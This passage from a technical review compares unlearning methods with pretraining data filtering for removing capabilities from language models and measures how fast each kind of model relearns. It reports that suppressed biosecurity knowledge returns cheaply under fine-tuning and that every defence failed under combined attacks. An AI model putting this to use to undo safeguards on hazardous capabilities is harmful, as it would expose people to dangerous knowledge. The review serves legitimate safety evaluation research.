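Despite these limits, stored knowledge of the forget domain seems the most likely source of most of the gap. Half of the reference model's pretraining was on Korean, and it would be odd if a general benefit of extra training outweighed the knowledge gained from that.

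### Copying an unlearned model

Developers who want to unlearn something from a large model have no oracle to copy, because unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of training one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three ordinary unlearning methods: RMU and two that act on the model's outputs.

Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, trains the model to do worse on the forget domain and well on the retain domain, by minimising

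$$-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}},$$

where both terms are ordinary prediction losses. Nothing in this formula tells training when to stop making the forget loss worse. Maximizing Entropy, or MaxEnt, has a definite target. It minimises the KL divergence between the model's forget-domain predictions and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and again adds the retain loss.

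In the language experiments, the reference model began with a loss of 3.47 nats on Korean. At the strongest setting tested, MaxEnt raised this to 12.38 nats, almost exactly the loss from guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. GradDiff raised it to 35.13 nats, far worse than guessing, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability below one in a trillion. Both methods did little harm to English, where the loss rose from 4.94 nats to 4.99 with MaxEnt and 5.08 with GradDiff. RMU was much less selective. Even its mildest setting raised the English loss to 5.46 nats, while raising the Korean loss only to 7.27.

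These models don't behave like an oracle, a model that has never learned Korean. An oracle is unlikely to avoid the correct token as consistently as the GradDiff model does, so a low enough score can itself be a sign of suppression.

In the arithmetic experiment, just ten training steps with MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. So few steps probably didn't erase everything the model had learned in 1,000 steps of pretraining.

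Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a new network with random weights, a procedure they call *Unlearn-and-Distill*. They trained the student on the same data and for the same number of steps as the original model. This creates another pair with similar outputs and different histories, this time without an oracle teacher.

The unlearned models relearned quickly, while their distilled copies relearned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. This held for all three methods in both experiments, although the result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic. There the unlearned model still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division questions correctly and only 62% of addition and subtraction questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a poor trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

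A student model learns only from its teacher's outputs, but those outputs may still carry traces of an unlearned capability, even when the teacher scores low on it. In another experiment, the same team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a new model, which then relearned the skill easily. So a distilled copy of a model that once had a capability isn't automatically as good a negative control as a model pretrained on filtered data.

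### UNDO and the models in between

Distilling into a completely new network takes about as much training as pretraining did. Lee and colleagues looked for something cheaper, and the method they came up with also produces models between the two extremes. They call it *Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs*, or *UNDO*. It starts with an unlearned model, damages its weights, and then distils the undamaged version into the damaged one until the retain-domain performance comes back. The damage follows the formula

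$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random weights of the kind used to start a new network. The number $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the size of the noise. With $\alpha=0$ the weights stay as they are, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student is a new random network, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

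In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.1, so with $\alpha=0.6$ each weight became 40% of its old value plus 6% of a random value. Most of the damage therefore came from shrinking the weights, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can work. When they varied both numbers, $\alpha$ affected how slowly the model relearned much more than $\beta$ did.

They scored each model on a scale between its two extremes,

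$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is forget-domain performance after relearning. If relearning brought the unlearned model to 80% accuracy, the filtered one to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, to take invented figures, robustness would be 0.5.

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds each. Higher values damaged the model more, which slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. In the language experiment the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha=0.2$ made a noticeable difference. In arithmetic, meaningful gains appeared only from about $\alpha=0.55$. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the treatment used 60–80% of the computing power.

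An elicitation diagnostic might correctly classify one suppressed model and one never-learned model because of some irrelevant difference between them. A graded series with eleven levels of damage is a stricter test, because the diagnostic's readings should also follow the order of the damage levels. The series would show where the diagnostic switches from "elicitation" to "teaching", and whether it switches gradually or all at once.

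Surviving bacteria can be counted directly, but researchers have no such count for the Korean that survives in a model. $\alpha$ measures only how much they damaged the weights, and the arithmetic results suggest that equal steps in $\alpha$ can have very unequal effects. The robustness score comes from relearning, so using it to confirm that relearning speed tracks stored knowledge would be circular.

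Heavier damage also comes with a longer repair, and either might affect relearning for reasons unrelated to Korean. The fresh copy is some evidence against this, since it was built entirely by distillation and learned Korean no more slowly than the oracle. It would still help to damage and repair the oracle at each value of $\alpha$, because the oracle never knew Korean and any slowdown would have to come from the procedure itself.

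The series was harder to produce with a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions from Li and colleagues' benchmark as the forget domains. At $\alpha=0.25$ the model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its score on a test of general knowledge dropped from 55% to 49%. At $\alpha=0.35$ the score recovered only to 37%, and at $\alpha=0.6$ it stayed at 25%, the guessing rate. The repair used 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of the number used in Gemma's original training, and they think this was too few.

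This test also had no baseline Gemma model that had never learned the capability, so it could show that UNDO slowed relearning but not how close the treated model came to that baseline. Other experiments provide this comparison at larger scales, using models of 254 million parameters and more trained on filtered data.

### Later reflections and objections

The paper's first author, Bruce Lee, drew a broader conclusion in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Lee argues that networks learn weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many behaviours at once rather than each capability being stored separately. Most unlearning methods change those weights only slightly, so fine-tuning can lower the loss most easily by reconnecting the old structure. On this view, robust removal requires enough damage to break up that structure,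 and more damage means more compute to repair the model. Lee suspects that no low-compute method will ever robustly remove a capability from an ordinary network.

Oracle matching is good evidence for part of this. If training a model to copy the outputs of a perfect never-learned model doesn't remove the capability, then training it on a less exact imitation of ignorance probably won't either. The claim about every possible method goes well beyond the experiments, which covered only small models and a handful of techniques. Lee offers it as a suspicion and admits having no formal argument for the underlying assumption that reconnecting the old structure will be the easiest route for fine-tuning. The essay also describes damage as apparently necessary but not sufficient for robust removal.

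The essay also suggests why fresh copies don't inherit hidden capabilities. In research on *subliminal learning*, a student picked up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if the two had started from the same initial weights. A fresh copy starts from different weights. But an UNDO student starts from a damaged version of its teacher's weights, so if the damage is light, some hidden knowledge might both survive in the weights and pass from the teacher during the repair.

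In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs much from data filtering. The commenter argued that an RMU model produces something like noise when it recognises forget-domain text and behaves normally otherwise, so a student that copies it would learn roughly as much as one trained on text that a classifier had filtered to remove the forget domain.

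One of the researchers replied that a teacher's predictions can leak information even on harmless text. For example, if a teacher knows that a company has data centres in two cities, one public and one secret, it will give the secret city some probability on a sentence about the public one, and the student can learn it from there. The team had seen something similar when it removed forget-domain text from the distillation data without first unlearning the teacher. The student still performed well on the forget domain in the experiment with stories, although the filtering worked in the one with English and Korean.

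The commenter was only about 60% confident that RMU models would behave as described, and neither side had run the experiment that would settle it. Still, the exchange is a reason to choose the domain of a calibration case carefully. A teacher model rarely has to predict Korean in English text, but it often has to predict medical terms in a biology article. A distilled copy that works as a negative control for Korean might therefore be a poor one for medicine.

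The same commenter found the UNDO results underwhelming, because reaching 50% robustness took around 30% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch, and they had hoped for near-perfect robustness at about 1%. One of the researchers guessed that they had undertrained the original models, which would lower the compute needed for retraining and so make UNDO's share look larger. The compute is less of a problem for anyone building calibration cases, because they can train small models several times. Undertraining could matter more, since a model trained on a billion tokens of Korean may store it less firmly than a commercial model trained on far more, and the gap in relearning speed could be different in the commercial model.

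## Pretraining with a domain removed, compared with unlearning it afterwards

Three research groups have compared data filtering with unlearning on ordinary text, in models with 61 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike Lee and colleagues in their work on Korean and arithmetic, they didn't match the models' outputs first, so the models could start relearning from quite different losses. But the conditions are much closer to those a developer would face, because the forget domains, medicine and biology, overlap heavily with the text around them, and the filters made mistakes.

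### Relearning cost after filtering and after RMU

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from web text in three ways. *Document filtering* drops a whole page if a classifier rates it as medical. *Loss masking* keeps the page but leaves the medical tokens out of the loss, so the model still gets them as context but isn't trained to predict them. *Token removal* also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model doesn't get them as context either. If a cookery article had one sentence about food poisoning, document filtering would probably keep the whole article, while the other two methods would act only on that sentence.

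Researchers used RMU, an unlearning method, to make a suppressed model for comparison with models pretrained on filtered data. They then fine-tuned every model on medical papers and measured how much training each needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that loss fastest.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal 13 times as many. The RMU model's savings therefore ranged from a third to more than nine tenths, depending on how thoroughly the researchers had filtered the control's training data.

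In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Their *weak filter* removed the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier placed under biology. Their *strict filter* also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The RMU model needed fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology to return to the baseline's biology loss, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the strictly filtered model 92 million. The full training set held about 137 million tokens of biology.

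| Model and forget domain | Never-learned control | Control's relearning cost divided by the RMU model's | Savings of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Loss masking | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Token removal | 13 | 0.92 |
| 254 million parameters, biology | Weak filter | 6.5 | 0.85 |
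| 254 million parameters, biology | Strict filter | 7.1 | 0.86 |

The suppressed model relearned faster in all five comparisons, as the conjecture predicts. The size of the gap varied widely, even between the two studies' document-level filters (1.5 against 6.5), and the studies differ in so many ways that stored knowledge may not be the reason. When Glarou and Jaggi also suppressed medicine during pretraining, filtered models needed more than twice as much training to relearn it, so slow relearning can have causes other than missing knowledge.

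Rathi and Radford's RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. Since the RMU model still finished first, the loss curves must cross, and a test that stopped very early would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

Some of that early drop probably doesn't depend on medical knowledge. RMU scrambles a model's activations on medical text, which can make it bad at predicting even the ordinary English in a medical paper. A little fine-tuning may be enough to repair that.

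The effect of model size is less clear. In Rathi and Radford's series, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. That share shrank faster for RMU than for filtering, so the gap between the two methods widened as models grew.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the opposite trend for filtering. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. The researchers kept viral proteins out of pretraining for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the excluded proteins. The amount of fine-tuning data needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining tokens, grew with model size.

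The two findings may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose a model ten times larger needs three times as many fine-tuning tokens to relearn the domain. The ratio of fine-tuning tokens to pretraining tokens then triples if both models had the same amount of pretraining, but falls by 70% if the larger model had ten times as much.

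Maiwald and colleagues also found that recovery cost less than $80 of computing for the largest model and took less than half a percent of the pretraining tokens at every model size. They had no unlearned model for comparison, so their results can't show whether one would have recovered faster. But they do show that teaching a never-learned capability can be quick in absolute terms, so an evaluator who saw fast improvement without a control could easily mistake new learning for elicitation.

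Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, held the amount of fine-tuning fixed instead, giving filtered language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters about half a million tokens on each missing subject. The larger models recovered less, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. They point out that this is expected, since half a million tokens is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data.

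### Hazard-related biology at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of the comparisons. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the final stage of 50 billion included more scientific and instructional material. The forget domain was text linked to biological hazards, which is much narrower than biology as a whole.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms. The *strong filter* dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8.4% of the web documents. The *weak filter* did the same to the web text, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones were trained on a little of the remaining text twice. Even the version of the filter that needed the most compute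 took less than 1% of the training compute to build and run.

The suppressed models were copies of the unfiltered baseline treated with circuit breaking. Some were also trained to withstand disturbances to their activations. O'Brien and colleagues tested all the models on Li and colleagues' biosecurity questions, which cover background knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous material.

A model could do nearly as well on those questions as the unfiltered baseline without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% and the baseline had reached only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they kept 1,076 questions and compared the probabilities the model gave each answer separately, so it never saw the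 options side by side.

| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions dropped | Each answer scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models scored at chance when they couldn't compare answer options, but about ten points above chance when they could. General biology knowledge or text that slipped past the filter might explain some of the difference, though both should also help when the models can't compare options. Remaining shortcuts in the questions seem more likely. In another experiment, the researchers added deliberately false biology to the filtered models' training, and scores often rose even though the models can't have learned correct facts from that material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns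 in the questions.

This complicates relearning experiments that measure accuracy. If false biology can raise a model's score, true biology can also raise it by changing how the model takes tests, and an evaluator could mistake the improvement for regained or newly taught knowledge. The range of scores is also narrow, with only about 11 points between guessing and the baseline on the second test.

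Circuit breaking kept scores slightly lower than filtering did on multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher when each answer was evaluated separately. So the two kinds of model were hard to tell apart by their scores before any fine-tuning.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better than the circuit-broken ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on papers in the forget domain for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and tracked their scores. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training methods, since other groups had consistently undone those methods within several hundred steps.

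The study doesn't give a precise figure for savings because it reports scores over a fixed amount of training, not the number of tokens each model needed to match the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues cite 10,000 steps as the most training needed to recover the lost performance. Under either reading, the gap between filtering and circuit breaking is large.

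Even the higher barrier costs little to overcome. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full run of this fine-tuning would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data is available. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on their datasets and test questions, which cover only fairly harmless material.

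### What the models recovered without being taught

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of hazard-related papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the suppressed models' biosecurity scores rose, but the filtered models' scores didn't change.

This is stronger evidence of stored knowledge than a difference in speed. The circuit-broken model could hardly have learned specialised biology from general articles, and if the articles had contained enough to teach it, the filtered models should have improved too. Hinton and Plaut's network also recovered pairs that they left out of retraining, but it had forgotten them accidentally, whereas the circuit-broken model recovered knowledge that had been deliberately suppressed.

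The test needs a never-learned control, though, because some gains of this kind don't come from hidden knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on only non-viral proteins improved a filtered model's predictions about viral ones. The model had never seen viral proteins, so it presumably got better at the prediction task in general. An unfiltered model given the same training still made better predictions.

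A more surprising difference appeared when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered baseline, but the circuit-broken models often failed. Circuit breaking had disrupted how the models processed the subject, whereas filtering had removed facts without impairing reading comprehension.

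Success on such an "open-book" test is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored knowledge. Failure may be more informative, because if a model can use a passage about history but not an equally simple one about biology, somebody has probably interfered with its handling of biology. That inference is based on circuit breaking, and another suppression method might not cause the same failure. Every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with open-book questions.

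### Models that are both filtered and suppressed

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models. They published eighteen models in all, including some from partway through training. The set includes both filtered and unfiltered models, each with and without circuit breaking, so it is an obvious candidate for checking elicitation diagnostics.

The filtered and circuit-broken models are useful because they had little or no knowledge for circuit breaking to suppress. If circuit breaking made a network generally harder to train, these models should relearn much more slowly than models with filtering alone. The researchers saw at most a slight improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. Combining the two methods did help against attacks that put worked examples in the prompt or altered the model's activations, and it made the filtered models fail the open-book test.

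A model that never learned a domain can also learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the baseline. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

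Rathi and Radford argue that a model could recognise medical questions without knowing medicine because it only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as classifiers trained on the baseline's, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease.

A refusal doesn't show that a model knows the answer. An evaluator who trained the refusals away might find that the model had never learned it.

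### Gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test a third approach, *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). The model trains on biology, but SGTM confines that knowledge to a small set of weights, which the researchers then delete.

At each training step, the gradient gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. Setting a weight's gradient to zero leaves it unchanged. In every layer of the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and hidden units process each token. They then treated articles differently depending on their labels.

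| Articles | Change to ordinary training | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Gradients of all unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the rest | Reserved weights switched off | Unreserved weights only |
| The remaining 90% of the rest | None | Both |

Under the second rule, the model trains on other subjects without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers permanently set those weights to zero.

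The third rule allows for biology text that the labels missed. A passage about cells in an article on a scientist's life can update any weight, but it should mostly update the reserved ones, because they already provide much of the model's ability to predict biology text. Shilov and colleagues call this effect absorption. They found evidence for it in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, even without masking.

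On Wikipedia, the masked model and the strictly filtered model both needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology. The masked model kept more chemistry and medicine, but its general knowledge was slightly worse, equivalent to losing about 5% of its training compute.

This model trained on all the biology articles, so it isn't a never-learned model. It isn't a learned-then-suppressed one either, because nobody trained it to hide its biology afterwards, and deleting weights is more permanent than redirecting activations. It also never learned biology very well. Even before the deletion, its biology loss only matched what the baseline would have reached with 15% of the compute.

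Shilov and colleagues also compared how the masked model relearned biology with how a weakly filtered model did, having stopped the filtered model's training early so that both had about the same general knowledge. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, then matched the filtered model's. They suggest that the method removed some knowledge only superficially and the rest more deeply. Some of the early drop might also come from repairing damage caused by the deletion. A diagnostic could reasonably return either "elicitation" or "teaching" for such a model, so the model would be a poor control but an interesting intermediate case.

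Roland and colleagues extended the idea by adding a separate module for each restricted subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, they compared removing a module with filtering and with MaxEnt, one of the unlearning methods Lee and colleagues had used. About half a million tokens of fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, while models with a module removed resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models. Filtering therefore ranks above a third unlearning method as well.

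Roland and colleagues could also turn a module up gradually from zero to full strength, and the capability returned gradually while general performance stayed the same. With the module turned low, the model certainly has the knowledge in its weights, but that knowledge barely affects its answers. Researchers can rarely be so certain that a suppressed model still has the knowledge. Roland and colleagues used the adjustment to show where the knowledge was, and didn't use it to test elicitation diagnostics.

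### What a filtered model may still have read

*Filter leakage* is forget-domain text that gets past the filter, either as whole documents or as passages in documents on other subjects. The filtered model learns something about the domain from this text, so the amount of further training it needs to learn the domain understates what a model starting from nothing would need.

Rathi and Radford expressed each model's medical loss as the amount of compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach it. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, this was about one thirtieth of the full compute with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token removal. Both models scored around chance on the two medical exams, so the exams did not detect a large difference in what the models had learned. Much of that difference probably comes from medical passages in non-medical documents.

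They also tested leakage directly by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels and training new models on the resulting data. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high. Their best token classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more medical text, but it also removes more harmless text and makes the model worse overall.

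Shilov and colleagues put a number on leakage using the English and Spanish stories. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, trained a model with gradient masking, and worked out how many Spanish tokens would have brought an ordinary model to the same Spanish loss. Dividing by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens gives

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens}}.$$

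In one run with gradient masking, the model learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 in ordinary training, so leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish would let through about 7 million tokens, more than seven times the effective amount in the masked model. Leakage under gradient masking also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are very small.

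In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine and chemistry, serves as a rough check on the weak one. If those articles had contained a lot of biology, removing them should have made relearning much slower. Relearning took 92 million tokens (350 steps) with the strict filter, compared with 85 million (325 steps) with the weak one. Some of this small difference could come from losing chemistry that helps with learning biology. The strict filter could still have missed biology in articles on other subjects, such as biographies or farming.

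O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Results from the trained models are somewhat reassuring about the remaining 2%. Scores were near the guessing rate when each answer was presented on its own, and four combinations of stricter and looser filtering scored within about three points of one another on both tests. But all four began with the same list of terms, so they would all have missed a relevant document that avoided those terms.

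Halving the restricted text in a model's training data doesn't halve what the model learns from it. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data, so the filter missed the restricted documents in that half. The filtered models predicted the restricted subjects as well as the baseline had after 85% of its training. Models trained with the modular method did as well as the baseline had after 60%.

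Even a perfect filter wouldn't guarantee that a model lacks the capability. In a separate experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained a model without any of the stories about deadlines. It still predicted such stories as well as the baseline did 65% of the way through its training, because stories about deadlines use mostly the same language as other stories. Better labels can reduce leakage but can't prevent this transfer, since the model learns the shared material from text the developer meant to keep.

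## When slow relearning does not mean the knowledge was absent

A filter only decides which text a model trains on, so if some medical text gets through, nothing later in training counteracts it. Glarou and Jaggi also trained models to be bad at predicting the removed documents, and these models relearned medicine far more slowly than models that had only been filtered. An evaluator who takes slow relearning as a sign of missing knowledge could therefore be misled, because the speed also depends on how the developer trained the model.

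### Training against the removed documents

The DETER method pretrains a model on text from which a classifier has removed medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model gets one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Unlike ordinary training, gradient ascent makes the actual next token less probable, so the model gets worse at medical text.

The filter removed the most medical documents, which together made up 20% of the corpus's tokens, and the ascent steps used the most medical quarter of those. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. The ascent steps added about 2% to the compute. If each ascent step used as much text as an ordinary step, the largest model processed roughly 400 million tokens of medical text during ascent.

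They then fine-tuned every model on biomedical papers from PubMed, using the learning rate that worked fastest for that model. The table shows how many millions of tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on other PubMed papers.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER divided by document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
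| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

At the largest size, the DETER model, which was trained against medical text, needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, which had only been kept from seeing it. With the filtered model as the control, DETER's savings are about −19. The DETER model's loss on general text was only 0.01 above the baseline's, so it wasn't simply broken.

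The RMU column does not contradict the earlier comparisons, in which RMU models relearned faster than filtered ones, because in those comparisons RMU had real knowledge to suppress. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the model they had already filtered, which had little. The extra 0.04 to 0.05 million tokens are therefore roughly the number needed to repair what RMU did to the network. If RMU did similar damage in the earlier tests, part of the relearning there also went into repairs, and those tests slightly understated how much knowledge RMU had left in place.

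Gradient ascent has much less effect on a finished model. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the filtered 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents, relearning took only 1.06 times as long as with filtering alone. Suppression has to happen during pretraining to work this well, but it doesn't have to start at the beginning. When they started it 60% of the way through, relearning at this model size took 16.0 times as long as with filtering alone.

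### Why the suppressed models relearn slowly

DETER models may simply know less medicine than the filtered models, which picked up some from text that the filter missed. Gradient ascent may have removed that knowledge. Token filtering also catches stray medical passages, and at the largest model size it slowed relearning by a factor of only 2.2. If it removed most of the leaked knowledge, leakage accounts for about a twofold slowdown, and the remaining factor of nine comes from something else that gradient ascent did to the network. Glarou and Jaggi do not determine the cause.

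A worse starting point doesn't explain the slow relearning either. The largest DETER model did start with a PubMed loss 8.0 above the baseline's, compared with 0.2 for the filtered model. But in another experiment, the model with the higher starting loss relearned faster. Glarou and Jaggi varied how the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps its running averages of past gradients. Some models shared these averages between ordinary training and suppression, and others kept them separate. At 224 million parameters, the model with shared averages started 25.2 above the baseline and took 2.5 times as long to relearn as the filtered model, while the one with separate averages started only 8.1 above and took 3.4 times as long. Nearly all of the extra loss from sharing disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

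DETER models are hard to classify as calibration cases. Like never-learned models, they were pretrained in the ordinary way on filtered text, but they were also trained to predict a lot of medical text badly. The more troubling case would be a model that was trained normally on medical text, was also suppressed during pretraining, and kept the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi tried suppression without filtering at 113 million parameters, and it still slowed relearning. They suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity to learn medicine while also satisfying the suppression objective. Such a model could have plenty of medical knowledge and still relearn slowly, but Glarou and Jaggi didn't test any larger models.

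### What the PubMed target measures

The filtered model matched the baseline after 0.10 million tokens, about 0.0005% of its pretraining tokens, or around 50 excerpts from papers. That seems far too little to learn medicine from.

Much of what the filtered model learned was probably the style of research papers, such as their headings, citation formats and stock phrases about statistics. The baseline had trained on educational web pages, so papers were somewhat unfamiliar to it too. The filtered model started only slightly behind and could close the gap by learning how papers are written.

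Results on medical questions support this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers before fine-tuning and again when its PubMed loss first matched the baseline's. At 521 million parameters, each model's loss exceeded the baseline's by these amounts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | When PubMed loss matched the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
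| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model had completely caught up on the PubMed measure, but it was slightly worse at medical questions than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on papers may have made it worse at short questions in general, since its loss on biology and general subjects also rose a little. Either way, it showed no sign of having learned the medical knowledge it had missed.

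So the ratio of 20 compares the training needed to undo DETER with the training needed to pick up a style. The ratio is also imprecise, because DETER took about 51 training steps and the filtered model took only two or three, which gives a ratio of about 25 for two steps or 17 for three.

The slowdown is real, though. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the largest models to 16 million tokens, and at the end DETER was still worse at medical questions than the filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered model. The RMU model returned to the filtered model's level on these questions early in fine-tuning.

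### Why the ratios differ so much between studies

In two of Rathi and Radford's comparisons, never-learned models needed 1.5 and 13 times as much fine-tuning as suppressed ones. Shilov and colleagues found ratios of about 7, and O'Brien and colleagues reported more than 10. Averaging these ratios would be a mistake because each measures something different.

Shilov and colleagues' filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the baseline, about 2.3% of the size of the training set. As a share of training, that is thousands of times more than Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed. The target is probably one of the main reasons for the difference. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on biology articles from Wikipedia, the same source the baseline had trained on, so a filtered model couldn't catch up just by learning a style that was new to the baseline.

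Filter quality also matters, because text that slips past the filter lets a filtered model catch up sooner. Rathi and Radford set their filters to balance missed medical text against wrongly removed text. A similar balance would have left 15% of medical documents in Glarou and Jaggi's corpus, so they removed more text and caught 99%. This difference may partly explain why the slowdown from token filtering was nearly 9 times that from document filtering in Rathi and Radford's models, but only about 2 times in Glarou and Jaggi's. The test text may also have contributed, since Rathi and Radford's main medical test left out tokens unrelated to medicine, which makes style matter less.

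The learning rate can change the ratio even when the models stay the same. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps that various models needed to pass 60% on Li and colleagues' biosecurity questions. The models included one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B treated with RMU. At one learning rate, the RMU model needed 30 steps and the filtered model still hadn't passed after 510, so the ratio was at least 17. At a higher rate, the RMU model needed 23 steps and the filtered model needed 126, a ratio of about 5.5. The two also came from different base models, so neither ratio isolates the effect of training history.

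The filtered model's accuracy passed 60% in that test, although the unfiltered baseline built by O'Brien and colleagues had scored only about 50%. The filtered model must have gained something beyond what filtering had removed, and some of that may have been skill at taking the test. The figure of more than 10 is also less exact than the others, because it doesn't come from counting the tokens each model needed to reach a fixed target.

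Model size doesn't explain why the gap between RMU and filtering differs across studies. Rathi and Radford found that the gap widened as models grew, but Shilov and colleagues found a larger gap under document filtering in a model with about a seventh as many parameters. The suppressed models also differ because each team chose how strongly to apply RMU, and applying it more strongly can leave more damage to repair. The same kind of model relearned faster in each study, but the size of the difference depends on how each team measured it.

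### Models trained to resist fine-tuning

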